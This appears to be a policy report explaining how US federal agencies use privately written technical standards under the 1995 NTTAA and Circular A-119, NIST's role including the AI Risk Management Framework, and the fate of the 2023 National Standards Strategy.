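# US policy of private-sector-led standards and NIST's convening role in AI

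## Standards, guidelines and regulations: how they differ and who writes them

In the United States, private organisations write most technical standards, which specify how to make, test or describe something so that different people do it the same way. Federal agencies help write these standards and use them. Congress, in a 1995 Act, and the White House budget office, in a policy called Circular A-119, have told agencies to use private standards before writing their own. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory laboratory agency in the Department of Commerce, supports this system by researching measurement, publishing advice and bringing the parties together.

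The same arrangement now covers artificial intelligence. NIST publishes a framework for managing AI risk, its staff work on the committees that write international AI standards, and one of its offices, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. NIST cannot compel a company to take part in any of this. This voluntary system grew up around things like building codes, toys and wireless equipment, and it may not suit the risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). It is also unclear how voluntary NIST's guidance remains once purchasing rules and state laws start to cite it.

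### What the words mean

Even people in the field use "standard" loosely. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a set of slides for a March 2026 webinar, distinguishes standards from the voluntary guidelines that NIST and other agencies regularly produce. The slides use the strict definition from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), an independent body in Geneva. For ISO, a document counts as a standard if it gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, and if it was "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body".

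Under that definition, a standard differs from a guideline in who agreed to the text and which body approved it, not in how strict the content is. The definition itself includes the word "guidelines", so a standard can consist largely of advice. Guidelines that are not standards can also be long and exacting.

For example, Wi-Fi uses the 802.11 standards, which come from IEEE, a private non-profit body, and specify, among other things, the frequencies a home network should use. In AI, the usual example is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", roughly the policies and procedures an organisation uses to keep its AI work under control.

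In the current version of its circular, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2016) reserves the term "voluntary consensus standard" for standards from bodies that meet five tests. The process must be open to interested parties and balanced, so that no single interest dominates. The body must also give objectors due process, offer an appeal, and reach consensus, which OMB defines as general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. OMB also recognises the "government-unique standard", which an agency writes for its own use and which would often fail ISO's consensus test, so the federal definition of "standard" is wider than ISO's. NIST writes some standards itself, the Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) for government computer systems, but these are the exception.

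A guideline is advice that NIST publishes on its own authority, and it is not binding by itself. For example, NIST investigates building failures, such as the collapses of the World Trade Center and of Champlain Towers South in Surfside, Florida, and recommends ways to make similar buildings safer. NIST's *Documentary Standards* explains that other groups, such as the International Code Council, may then turn these recommendations into standards and building codes, often with help from NIST researchers.

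In November 2026, for example, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems, with a new index of attacks on AI agents, and asked for comments by 18 December. NIST intends the taxonomy to inform later standards by giving people a common vocabulary. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its name for AI, which is why the draft refers to "SI systems". The new name refers to the same technology, and some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate.

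A regulation is a legally binding rule made by a government body. Under the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, compliance is mandatory for technical regulations and voluntary for standards. ISO's vocabulary, however, allows for mandatory standards, which is one reason people confuse the terms. The European Union's AI Act is a binding regulation that prohibits some uses of AI and places duties on the makers of systems it classes as high-risk.

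### Toys, and how a private text becomes law

A standard and a regulation can be the same text, as toy safety rules show. ASTM International, a private standards body, publishes a toy safety standard called F963, which covers hazards from sharp edges to magnets. For example, if a pompom comes off a toy during testing, it must not fit through a hole 1.75 inches wide. In 2008 Congress made F963 mandatory, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) now enforces it as part of its own rules.

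A legislature or agency can make a privately written standard binding by citing it in a law or regulation, without copying out the text. This is called incorporation by reference. It is common enough that NIST keeps a public database of the standards that agencies use in regulation and purchasing, according to StandardsPortal's *Government Use of Standards*.

The government keeps some control over the private standards it incorporates into regulation. In CPSC's *Safety Standard Mandating ASTM F963 for Toys* (2024), the Commission allowed ASTM's 2023 revision to become the mandatory version, which toys made after 20 April 2024 must meet. The Commission also leaves out sections that restate existing federal rules, such as the one on flammability. But incorporated standards remain under private copyright, according to ANSI's *Standards FAQs*. Anyone can read F963 in ASTM's online reading room,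 though CPSC's *Toy Safety* says readers may have to buy the other ASTM standards that F963 cites.

Conformity assessment means showing that a product, process, organisation or person meets stated requirements. OMB's definition includes a supplier's own declaration, testing, inspection, and certification by an outside body. A laboratory accepted by the CPSC must do most of the testing on toys meant for children 12 or younger, and the manufacturer or importer must then issue a certificate. CPSC's *Third Party Testing* puts the number of accepted laboratories at more than 600 worldwide, for all kinds of children's products.

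A similar system is beginning to form for AI. A company can have an outside auditor certify it against ISO/IEC 42001, and an accreditation body, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) affiliate ANAB, checks the auditor. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* lists a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for judging whether auditors are fit to do the work. ANAB accredited the British certifier BSI (2026) in March 2026, and BSI already held equivalent British and Dutch accreditations.

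The 42001 auditor examines how an organisation manages its AI work, whereas the toy laboratory tests the toy itself. A customer who sees a 42001 certificate therefore learns little about what any particular model will do.

### Who writes American standards

Professional societies, trade associations, fire-safety experts and groups of companies all publish standards in their own fields, and no single body is in charge. Some of these publishers are consortia, which companies form to meet one commercial need and which often limit participation to members. According to NIST's webinar slides, technical protocols for AI agents, among other things, sometimes come from outside the formal standards bodies.

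ANSI, a private non-profit organisation, coordinates the US standards system to the extent that anyone does. Five engineering associations and three government agencies founded it in 1918 for that purpose. ANSI does not write standards, though many have "ANSI" in their names. It accredits the procedures of about 240 standards developers and approves their documents as "American National Standards" if the developers have followed its due-process rules. There are more than 13,000 of these standards.

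ANSI is also the US member of ISO and, through a national committee, of the IEC. Much of the work on AI standards happens in a joint ISO/IEC subcommittee, SC 42, which produced 42001 and has dozens of other standards finished or under way. Interested US parties take part through a "technical advisory group", which settles on a national position. NIST staff contribute to many SC 42 projects. The NIST slides describe government agencies as "one set of stakeholders among many".

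ANSI's *Federal Engagement in Standards-Related Activities* says that most standards in US markets are developed with little or no government involvement. ANSI is not a neutral source, since it exists to promote private leadership and sells standards through its web store. The same page also says that ANSI's members include over 70 federal and state agencies or departments. The two claims are compatible, because agencies can take part often and still account for a minority of the people and the work.

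Other countries give the state a larger role. ANSI says its counterpart abroad is almost always a government entity, though in Europe, Germany's DIN and Britain's BSI are private bodies. The European Union is distinctive in linking standards to legislation. The European Commission can ask the European standards bodies to write standards to support a particular law, as it did for the AI Act. Once the Commission has formally accepted such a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the law.

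In China the state runs the system more directly. The Standardization Administration, a government body, oversees national standards, some of which are compulsory, including a 2025 standard on labeling AI-generated content. The United States has no general mechanism of either kind. An American standard gains legal force one case at a time, when a legislature, an agency or a party to a contract relies on it.

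### What NIST is

Congress founded NIST in 1901, as the National Bureau of Standards, because of what NIST (2009) calls a "second-rate measurement infrastructure" that lagged behind those of Britain, Germany and other economic rivals. Measurement is still its core work. NIST runs laboratories, calibrates instruments, and develops ways to measure what industry needs measured, from radiation doses to the performance of an AI model. Its formal mission is to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness, and nothing in that mission makes it a safety agency.

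NIST contributes to standards mostly by lending its expertise. In early 2023 it counted nearly 570 technical staff taking part in more than 300 standards organisations and over 3,000 activities. It also describes itself as a "convener" that hosts conferences, collects views from companies and universities, and trains officials from other agencies to use standards properly. Congress has charged it with coordinating the government's standards work with the private sector's, but StandardsPortal's *U.S. Standards System* notes that it has no control or oversight over other agencies' standards work. Its influence therefore depends on being technically right and on bringing people together.

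### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's best-known AI document is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guideline published on 26 January 2023. It applies to any sector and any kind of AI system, and it describes a process for handling risk without prescribing a fixed set of controls. The process has four functions: "govern" (the policies and responsibilities inside an organisation), "map" (identifying risks in the setting where a system will operate), "measure" (tracking those risks with metrics and tests) and "manage" (putting resources into the risks that matter most). Many people call the framework a standard. *Nist Standards*, from the standards body IEEE, applies the word to NIST's publications in general, including guidance. The AI RMF is not a standard under ISO's definition, because NIST issued it on its own authority. The confusion is understandable, since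 the framework feeds into real standards. According to NIST's slides, standards have explicitly referenced it, and NIST has said that it wants international standards to incorporate it. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which is also voluntary, set a precedent by becoming the basis of an ISO/IEC standard.

### How a voluntary document becomes binding

These distinctions matter because a document's status often changes. F963 was voluntary for toymakers until a statute made it mandatory. A contract can have the same effect on a smaller scale. If a buyer writes a framework into the terms of a purchase, the seller must comply with it, even if the framework is labeled voluntary.

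Courts and regulators can gradually give a well-known guideline legal weight by treating it as the measure of what a careful company would have done. Morrison Foerster advised clients in *NIST Releases Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) that NIST publications often become industry practice and may serve as a yardstick in regulators' inquiries. The law firm cited a 2016 blog post in which the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, wrote that the core functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework corresponded with alleged lapses it had challenged in its enforcement actions. That falls well short of a legal duty to follow the framework, but a company under investigation would rather have followed it.

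Andrew Burt, a lawyer who co-founded the firm BNH.ai, expected something similar for AI. In an interview that AIwire (2023) published the day after the AI RMF came out, he saw its voluntary nature as an advantage and said, "I think it's going to set the standard". The framework carries no penalties of its own, and AIwire wrote that it would probably never have the force of law.

If legislatures and buyers do rely on the AI RMF, the form of its text will cause trouble. F963 sets requirements that a laboratory can check, and the Commission could adopt most of them as they stood. The AI RMF describes a flexible process for organisations of every kind, which was sensible for a guideline. A toy inspector can hold a pompom over a hole and see whether it drops through, but no comparable test exists for whether a company has "governed" its AI.

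## The 1995 Act and Circular A-119: how agencies choose a standard

Congress itself chose the private standard for toys and made it mandatory. Usually an agency has to choose, whether it is writing a safety rule or buying software. Two documents govern how it does so. They are section 12 of the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 (NTTAA), which President Clinton signed in March 1996, and Circular A-119, in which OMB tells agencies how to carry out the Act. According to a short Department of Energy guide, *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995*, the Act continued a shift that began under the Circular in the 1980s, as the executive branch moved from developing its own standards to using those developed by others.

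### Two duties in one section of law

Section 12 contains a duty for NIST and a broader duty for every federal agency.

Subsections (a) and (b) of U.S. Congress' *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* (1996) added two duties to NIST's founding statute. The first is to coordinate agencies' use of private-sector standards, "emphasizing where possible" those from private consensus organisations. The second is to coordinate the standards and conformity assessment work of federal, state and local governments with that of the private sector, to remove needless duplication.

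Under subsection (d) of U.S. Congress' *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* (2014), as later amended, all agencies "shall use technical standards" from voluntary consensus standards bodies to carry out "policy objectives or activities determined by the agencies". The agency therefore sets the goal and uses the private standard to achieve it. Agencies must also consult the private bodies, and must join in their work when that serves the public interest and fits the agency's mission and budget.

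The same subsection allows an agency to use something else if using a consensus standard would be "inconsistent with applicable law or otherwise impractical" and the agency's head sends OMB an explanation. OMB summarises these explanations for Congress once a year. Congress attached no penalty and did not require OMB to approve the explanations.

Subsection (d) uses "technical standards" broadly, to include specifications based on performance or design "and related management systems practices". The term would cover both a test of what an AI model can do and ISO/IEC 42001. The notes in the U.S. Code's *Establishment, functions, and activities* show that the subsection is still in force.

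### The order of preference

OMB last revised the Circular in January 2016, replacing a 1998 version. In *New Regulatory Policy Development*, Weiss describes the revision as an effort to incorporate nearly two decades of experience, including changes in trade and technology. OMB planned to review the new text within five years, but NIST's *Key Federal Law and Policy Documents* still listed the 2016 version as current in September 2025.

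The Circular's five tests for a consensus body (openness, balance, due process, appeal and consensus) all concern procedure. Under due process, for instance, OMB expects written public rules, adequate notice of meetings, enough time to review drafts, access to other participants' objections and an impartial way to resolve conflicts. The required appeals process covers only procedural complaints. A body could pass all five tests and still publish a technically poor standard, which is one reason agencies keep the right to decline to use a standard.

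A standard that includes patented technology qualifies only if the body's policy also makes the patents available to users on non-discriminatory terms, either free or for a reasonable royalty. The body's nationality does not affect whether its standards qualify. ANSI says that all the developers it accredits meet the federal definition.

When a suitable consensus standard exists, an agency must use it instead of a government-unique one. If using the consensus standard would be unlawful or impractical, OMB wants the agency to consider other private standards next, provided they meet its needs, have good technical and economic results and are widely used in the market. A specification from a closed industry consortium would fit this category. The agency's last option is a standard of its own. Many commenters had asked OMB for this flexibility, particularly for emerging technologies whose standards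 "may or may not precisely follow" the usual consensus process. The flexibility could matter a good deal for the technical protocols of AI agents.

The ranking is flexible, because OMB also tells agencies to judge each standard case by case. How well the standards body followed the five tests is only one of many factors. An agency should consider how much the standard protects the public, whether its wording is too detailed or not detailed enough, and how far knowledge has advanced since the last revision. It should also consider whether small companies could comply, whether the agency could enforce the standard, and whether membership fees or other barriers keep public interest groups off the committee. Where feasible, the agency should prefer a performance standard, which states the required result and leaves the method open.

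NIST's AI RMF probably belongs with the "other" standards in this scheme. It did not come from a consensus body, and it is not really a government-unique standard because NIST did not write it specifically for government use. ISO/IEC 42001 presumably counts as a consensus standard. On a plain reading, then, an agency that could meet its need equally well with either text would have a reason to prefer the private one.

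### What counts as impractical

Agencies get most of their flexibility from the word "impractical". OMB applies it to any standard that would fail to serve the agency's needs, would be infeasible, inadequate, ineffectual or inefficient, or would "impose more burdens, or be less useful, than the use of another standard". The last criterion is a low bar, because the agency only has to show that something else would work better, even if the consensus standard is adequate. The Circular also leaves the judgment to the agency, giving it discretion "in all cases" to decline to use a consensus standard.

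Some real exceptions show what agencies have done with this. Donaldson and Rioux (2012), in *Fifteenth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards*, list the four that agencies added in fiscal 2011:

- The Labor Department's mine safety agency wrote its own rule on rock dust in coal mines, because the two relevant ASTM standards did not include new findings from government researchers.
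- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped relying on a 1969 standard for radiation monitoring that nobody had ever revised. It put two of its own guidance documents in the standard's place, and each counted as an exception.
- The Labor Department's workplace safety agency wrote a single rule for shipyards that drew on five private standards. It argued that companies would find one free rule less burdensome than buying and using many separate standards.

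Several of these reasons would also apply to AI. Research on dangerous capabilities advances faster than standards committees work, and a test can become outdated within months.

OMB's policy also leaves agencies' legal powers unchanged. Regulators with authority from Congress still decide how much risk is acceptable and what level of protection to require, and purchasing agencies still decide what capabilities they need.

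The Circular does restrict an agency when a consensus body is already working on a suitable standard and will probably finish in time for the agency to use it. The agency then "should not develop its own standard" and should take part in the private work or at least follow it. This situation is likely in AI because ISO and IEC have many AI standards under way, so an agency could find itself waiting. But the restriction depends on when the agency needs the standard, which the agency itself knows best.

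A World Trade Organization agreement also requires the United States to base its technical regulations on relevant international standards that exist or will soon be completed, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose.

### Federal staff on private committees

Agencies can also influence a standard by sending staff to help write it. OMB requires specific authorisation for staff who attend on an agency's behalf and at government expense. They should take part on an equal footing with other members, and can argue, propose text, vote and chair the committee unless a law or their own agency forbids it. Agencies on the same committee should agree a single position where they can.

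Federal officials can serve on a standards body's board. Federal ethics law restricts their involvement with outside organisations, but the Justice Department concluded in 1998 that it does not bar service on boards engaged in setting standards, because Congress had told agencies to take an active part in that work. In 2001 Congress also exempted standards work from a ban on paying membership and conference fees. An agency can also give a standards body grants, host its meetings or test draft standards jointly with it.

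Agency staff on a standards committee should avoid undue influence, or the appearance of it, and their presence does not mean that the agency endorses the result. The rule on undue influence is vague, and it probably matters most where government scientists know more than anyone else on the committee. Donaldson and Rioux counted 3,032 federal employees taking part in the work of 528 private bodies in fiscal 2011, excluding Defense Department staff.

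### The record of exceptions

Each agency reports its exceptions to NIST by the end of December. NIST publishes the reports and sends a summary to OMB, but it does not approve or reject the exceptions.

The latest figures come from the *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (Reczek, 2025). In fiscal 2024, two of the 23 reporting agencies added one exception each. The CPSC issued a rule on labels for button battery packaging, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a set of standard test conditions. No agency withdrew an exception, leaving 83 in use across the government, excluding the Defense Department and NASA, which report differently.

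The CPSC's response to Reese's Law, which requires certain warnings on battery packages, is a good example of the system working as intended. Staff reviewed 14 existing standards, including the toy standard F963 and three Australian ones, and found that none met the law's labeling requirements by itself. The Commission then wrote its own labeling rule, borrowing from several of them. For products that contain the batteries, it adopted a private standard from Underwriters Laboratories.

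The total has fluctuated since reporting began, mostly because of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The figures up to 2011 come from Donaldson and Rioux, the 2014 figure from NIST's *Eighteenth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards*, and the 2023 figure from Reczek's *Twenty-Seventh Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2024).

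| Fiscal year | Exceptions in use | What changed that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 4 | First year of reporting |
| 1999 | 33 | EPA's count rose from 3 to 28 |
| 2006 | 73 | Five new exceptions |
| 2007 | 48 | EPA's count fell from 50 to 23 |
| 2011 | 52 | Labor Department and Nuclear Regulatory Commission added two each |
| 2014 | 52 | One withdrawn, none added |
| 2023 | 81 | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission added one, on natural hazards at liquefied gas plants |
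| 2024 | 83 | CPSC and FTC added one each |

Civilian agencies rarely report passing over an existing consensus standard. Reczek takes this as a sign that the Act and the Circular are effective, but the reports do not measure how often agencies write their own standards. NIST's reporting form does not require agencies to list a government-unique standard "where no similar VCS [voluntary consensus standard] exists." The Defense Department alone listed over 21,000 government-unique standards around 2012, according to Donaldson and Rioux, and none of them appears in the total.

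The Act seems to require broader reporting than the Circular does. Its text requires an agency to explain any use of a standard from outside the consensus bodies. The Circular's reporting rules cover only government-unique standards used in place of consensus standards, so an agency that picks a consortium's specification apparently files no report.

The data are also somewhat unreliable. The CPSC gave its current total as zero on its fiscal 2024 form, but the table directly below lists three exceptions. The EPA complained in the 2012 report that the reporting had not been "a significant asset" in getting agencies to think strategically about standards.

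There is better evidence that agencies rely on private standards. In 2012, NIST's database of standards cited in federal regulations had 9,486 citations, more than 80 percent of them to standards written by private bodies. Agencies also reported 261 new uses of consensus standards in fiscal 2011, against four new exceptions.

### Paying to read the rules

One of OMB's stated reasons for relying on private standards is that the government saves the cost of writing its own. Standards bodies recover part of their costs by selling copies, so when an agency cites a standard in a regulation, people may have to buy a copy to find out what the law requires of them.

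Before the 2016 revision, some commenters told OMB that every incorporated standard should be free on the internet, while others defended the existing law. Standards bodies replied that many of them already let anyone read such standards online at no charge, though without a right to download or copy them, and they supported encouraging that practice. Commenters were less enthusiastic about a proposal for free plain-language summaries, and some doubted that anyone could usefully summarise a long and highly technical standard. One commenter pointed out that the free reading sites varied a lot in quality, and OMB added ease of access, registration and navigation to the factors agencies should consider.

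The Freedom of Information Act requires that incorporated material be "reasonably available" to the people it affects, and OMB left the meaning of that phrase to the Office of the Federal Register, which publishes federal rules. That office had decided in 2014 that agencies must summarise an incorporated standard and explain how people can obtain it, but it did not require free access. The Circular adds factors for agencies to weigh, such as the cost to readers and whether the public can read the standard free during the comment period, but says that the absence of one or more factors is not by itself a reason to reject a standard.

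The standards bodies reasonably argue that their work needs funding, and free reading access is mostly enough for a person who only wants to check a rule. It helps less if a company needs to search, copy or annotate the text. In 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington shifted the balance somewhat toward public access. ASTM and other standards bodies had sued Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit group, for posting incorporated standards online for free, and the court held that this was fair use. The ruling left the copyrights in place.

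For AI, the practical difference is that anyone can download NIST's guidelines free, while ISO and IEC sell theirs.

### Requiring a cyber test before buying a model

Suppose a federal agency wants to buy a general-purpose AI model to help its programmers. Before buying one, it wants the model tested for its ability to break into computer systems, and it wants to reject any model that is too good at this unless the safeguards are effective. No consensus standard exists for such a test.

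The agency can set the requirement because the Circular does not restrict its power to specify what it needs from a purchase. The Circular applies when the agency chooses the test for that requirement.

The agency should start by looking for existing standards, and OMB suggests a public request for information if the agency is unsure which ones exist. ISO/IEC 42001 will probably come up, but the agency can reasonably reject it as ineffective for this purpose because its audits do not test models. If a committee is drafting a standard for testing models, the agency should find out when it will be finished. The agency has no reason to wait for a draft that will be ready two years after the purchase, though it might send someone to help write it.

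If no suitable consensus standard exists, the Circular gives the agency several choices. It can adopt a test from a company, a university or a consortium, if the test is good enough. It can use another agency's test or write its own. It can also ask a standards body to develop one, or run its own process that follows the five consensus principles. It doesn't have to try these in order, although OMB's general preference for widely used private standards suggests looking at those first. An agency with little AI expertise would want help from CAISI.

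The agency should then write the requirement in terms of results, such as a maximum share of realistic intrusion tasks that the model may complete with its safeguards on. Because OMB prefers performance standards, the agency should not normally dictate how the developer trains the model or builds the safeguards.

The agency also has to decide whose test results to accept. The Circular does not favor either a supplier's own declaration or certification by an outside body, but it directs agencies to weigh the consequences of non-compliance against the cost of proving compliance. Here the supplier has an interest in a good result and a wrong one could have serious consequences, so there is a strong case for using an independent laboratory or having the government run the test itself.

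The paperwork is light. An agency that reports purchase by purchase must identify any government-unique test in the solicitation and let bidders suggest an alternative. If the agency rejects a consensus standard that a bidder proposes, it must explain why in its annual report. NIST's form does not require a report if nobody can identify a similar consensus standard. The solicitation rule does not apply to commercial off-the-shelf products, which may well include a model that the developer sells to everyone in the same form.

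A disappointed bidder cannot sue on the basis of the Circular, because OMB did not intend it to create new grounds for judicial review, but ordinary procurement law still applies.

The agency can therefore require its test, but only of companies that want its business. To require it of every developer, the agency would need a regulatory statute, because neither section 12 nor the Circular provides that authority. The hard parts of the test itself are technical, chiefly making it measure the danger reliably and making it difficult for developers to game.

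### What limits NIST

The text of these rules does not support the common claim that NIST may only convene others to write standards and cannot write them itself.

The U.S. Code's *Establishment, functions, and activities* (2024) lists what NIST may do, including a good deal of its own technical work. NIST may develop methods for testing "materials, mechanisms, structures, equipment, and systems", and develop and test communication protocols and data structures for computer systems. It may also do research "to develop standards and test methods to advance the effective use of computers". A test of an AI model's hacking ability would fit easily within these powers. In 2017 Congress told NIST to help set up a process to identify or, "if necessary, develop" new cryptography standards, and the same provision asked for recommendations consistent with the NTTAA. Congress evidently saw no conflict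 between the NTTAA and NIST developing standards, and NIST does write cryptography standards.

The prohibitions in these rules are quite narrow. Like any agency, NIST may not use a government-unique standard in place of a lawful and practical consensus standard, and it must explain any exception. A stricter ban covers only the program in which NIST supports voluntary guidance on cyber risks to critical infrastructure, such as power grids. There, NIST may not "prescribe or otherwise require" particular solutions, products or designs. No government body may use the information that companies share with NIST for that program to regulate them. Neither of the program's restrictions applies to NIST's AI work in general.

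Federal policy also discourages other actions that are lawful. NIST should not duplicate a standard that a private body is about to finish, and its staff should not dominate a committee. OMB describes private leadership with federal contributions as the government's "primary strategy" and calls cases in which the government plays "a leading or convening role" exceptional. If the Circular set the boundaries of NIST's work, convening would be a departure from the norm.

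Because of these preferences, a government official who proposes that NIST write an AI standard will have to explain why a private body should not do it. Defenders of the common claim could fairly say that this is what they mean by "confined". But this constraint rests on policy and habit, and an administration could change much of it without going to Congress.

NIST's lack of regulatory power limits it more than the agencies' duty to prefer consensus standards does. Its general list of functions doesn't allow it to make a company follow a standard, hand over a model for testing or pay a fine. If Congress repealed the duty to prefer consensus standards, NIST could write AI standards with a little less paperwork, but companies could still ignore them.

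The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) works under the same Act and Circular as NIST, but it wrote its own binding rule for battery labels under other statutes that give it power over consumer products.

Congress can give the Commerce Department that kind of power. Section 11 of the NTTAA, just before the section on standards, amended a law on high-strength bolts and other fasteners. Under the law as amended in 1996, a manufacturer could not sell the American-made fasteners it covered unless they met the applicable standards and an accredited laboratory had tested them. The Secretary of Commerce set the procedures for accrediting laboratories and could send officers to investigate.

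## The 2023 National Standards Strategy and its fate since 2025

The 1995 Act and Circular A-119 apply to toys and AI alike, and rivalry between countries plays little part in them. In May 2023 the Biden White House published the *United States Government National Standards Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technology*, which focused on particular technologies and foreign rivals. As a statement of policy, it left agencies' duties under the Act and the Circular unchanged. It added a list of technologies in which the government wanted more American influence over international standards, and a set of promises about how to gain that influence.

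The list has eight areas: communications, semiconductors, AI, biotechnology, positioning and timing services, digital identity, clean energy and quantum technology. The American Institute of Physics counted six more priority applications, ranging from biobanking to carbon capture. AI has a single entry, with the condition that its development be "trustworthy and risk-managed".

### The argument from competition with China

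The White House's reasoning starts from the commercial value of standards. A company whose patented technology is in a standard can collect licence fees from everyone who uses it, and a widely adopted standard opens new markets. In the 1990s, for example, a proposal from the American company Qualcomm became the basis for all 3G mobile phone standards.

The White House then accused China of trying to win these advantages by political means. It said China uses foreign investment and economic pressure to gain votes for its proposals, and steers work toward the standards bodies where it has the most influence. It also said China promotes standards, often through proxy companies, that entrench its market position regardless of technical merit.

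American companies, by contrast, decide for themselves whether to take part. Some stay away because the technology is immature or they want to protect proprietary information. Others have more urgent work for their engineers or don't know that a committee exists. Each decision can make sense for the company and still leave the United States unrepresented on a committee that matters to the country. This part of the argument is convincing whatever one thinks of China's conduct.

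The evidence that China is gaining ground is weaker. The White House cited 2019 NIST data on a selection of committees, which showed that American organisations led participation in IEEE but lagged far behind in the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a treaty body whose members are governments. The number of leadership positions that Americans held in ISO also fell by 10 percent between 2016 and 2021. These figures measure presence and don't show that worse standards resulted. The White House did not name any standard that China had pushed through against technical merit.

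The argument is also about who writes the standards, which is a separate question from how good they are. American companies could dominate every AI committee and still produce standards that do little about dangerous models.

### Four objectives

The White House set four objectives and divided them into eight "lines of effort".

The first objective, investment, rests on the idea that good technical proposals come out of research. The White House promised more money for research in the listed technologies, including "pre-standardization" research, which produces the measurements and test methods a committee needs before it can write a standard. It cited a request for $210 billion for all federal research and development in fiscal 2024, nearly $9 billion more than the year before. Standards work could receive only a tiny part of that total.

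To increase participation, the government promised to remove obstacles for American companies and researchers. These included long waits for the visas that foreign delegates need to attend meetings in the United States, and export control law, which the Commerce Department had already revised in 2022 so that companies could share certain technology during standards work. The White House also noted that some standards, such as those for traffic signals, bring large public benefits but give companies little reason to pay for developing them.

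Newcomers to standards work are hard to recruit because it earns engineers and academics less recognition than patents or publications do. The White House's workforce objective addresses this with proposals for university courses, training for federal staff, and a privately led centre of excellence to help smaller companies.

The fourth objective, "integrity and inclusivity", contains most of the response to China. The government would share information on standards with allies, seek more leadership posts for friendly countries, and train standards professionals from emerging economies.

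The strategy left private bodies in control of standards development. The White House wanted to "reaffirm and strengthen" private leadership "rather than abandon it", and described the government's role as "active—but appropriate". It made one notable exception, calling the government "uniquely suited to lead standards development on topics of national security". Its example was standards that give emergency services priority on communications networks during disasters. The same reasoning would cover tests of whether an AI model can help someone build a biological weapon, so an official who wanted NIST to lead on such tests could have cited the strategy.

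### The 2024 roadmap

In September 2023 NIST asked the public how to carry out the strategy. Its *Request for Information* (2023) contained 22 questions, on subjects from university teaching to the location of meetings. The answers informed an implementation roadmap, the White House's *U.S. Government National Standards Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2024), published in July 2024.

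The roadmap applies only to federal agencies. Its most useful idea is probably "standards readiness", a way to judge whether a technology is ready for a formal standard. A technology with low readiness still needs basic research, and one with medium readiness suits guidelines, best practices and consensus frameworks. A committee should start on a formal standard only when readiness is high. NIST's AI RMF fits the medium level, while tests for dangerous capabilities in frontier models are arguably still at the low level.

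A White House fact sheet set out what individual agencies were doing. These were some of the main tasks:

| Agency | Task | Money |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Coordinate agencies' standards work and set up a Standardization Center of Excellence with a private partner | Up to $15 million over five years |
| National Science Foundation | Encourage researchers who receive its grants to take part in standards work | No separate sum |
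| State Department | Promote open standards processes abroad and help other countries adopt international standards | No sum given |
| National Telecommunications and Information Administration | Support open wireless networks and help represent the United States at the ITU | $1.5 billion grant program under a 2022 law |
| International Trade Administration | Help exporters deal with foreign standards and rules, partly through attachés abroad | No sum given |

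The roadmap separates "immediate" actions from long-term ones but sets no completion date for either. Most of the immediate actions involve tracking existing programs or identifying opportunities. The few fixed intervals are for upkeep, such as revising the technology list every two years.

The strategy came with very little new money. Agencies were to pay for the immediate actions out of their existing budgets. For the other actions, the White House told them to develop "thoughtful, creative proposals" for extra funds, which would depend on the administration's budget requests and on Congress.

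The centre of excellence did receive funds. In October 2024, NIST chose ASTM International to run it, as Alder (2024) reported in *ASTM International wins $15 million from NIST to stand up standardization center*. NIST (2025) described the terms as up to $6 million for the first two years and up to $3 million a year for the next three, if Congress provides the money and the centre performs well.

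### What survived the change of administration

The Trump administration does not appear to have formally withdrawn the 2023 strategy or issued a direct replacement, but it has mostly stopped referring to the strategy. The strategy and roadmap are now on an archive of the Biden White House website, and NIST has marked its own fact sheet on the strategy as no longer updated. In June 2026, two NIST officials gave the agency's outside advisory committee a briefing on standards. The slides, *Bolstering American Leadership in Standards* (Evans and Leaman, 2026), cite ANSI's 2025 standards strategy and the president's 2025 National Security Strategy, but not the 2023 document.

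Much of the work has continued anyway. Nearly 200 people attended the first major workshop of the centre of excellence, now called ASCET, in May 2025 (ASTM International, 2025). ASTM International (2026) announced its online information hub in January 2026. By June the centre had published surveys of standards activity in AI, quantum technology and biotechnology, and was building a tool for assessing standards readiness. NIST also sends a newsletter on international standards to more than 1,500 federal employees every two weeks. A new program pays for standards projects by NIST staff, using a funding increase that Congress first provided in fiscal 2023.

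The commitment to private leadership also survived. NIST's current priorities, published in September 2025, include continuing to promote voluntary international standards led by industry and driven by the market. Congress wrote NIST's role as convener and federal coordinator into law in 2022, so that role doesn't depend on any White House strategy.

The attitude to other countries has changed more. In 2023 the White House wanted a neutral playing field on which the best technology would win. The 2025 National Security Strategy, which Evans and Leaman quote, says American technology and standards should "drive the world forward". The European Union was a partner in 2023, with its own arrangement for sharing information about standards. Evans and Leaman list it alongside China as a concern, because European standards that support EU regulations may put American companies at a disadvantage.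 The 2023 promise to train standards professionals from emerging economies has no obvious counterpart in NIST's current priorities.

### What the AI Action Plan asks of NIST

The Trump administration's main statement on AI standards is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. The plan calls for the spread of American AI systems, hardware and standards "throughout the world". The full text, available as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), gives NIST several jobs:

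- NIST should bring together companies, agencies and researchers in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture to speed up national standards for AI systems. The same projects should measure how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks.
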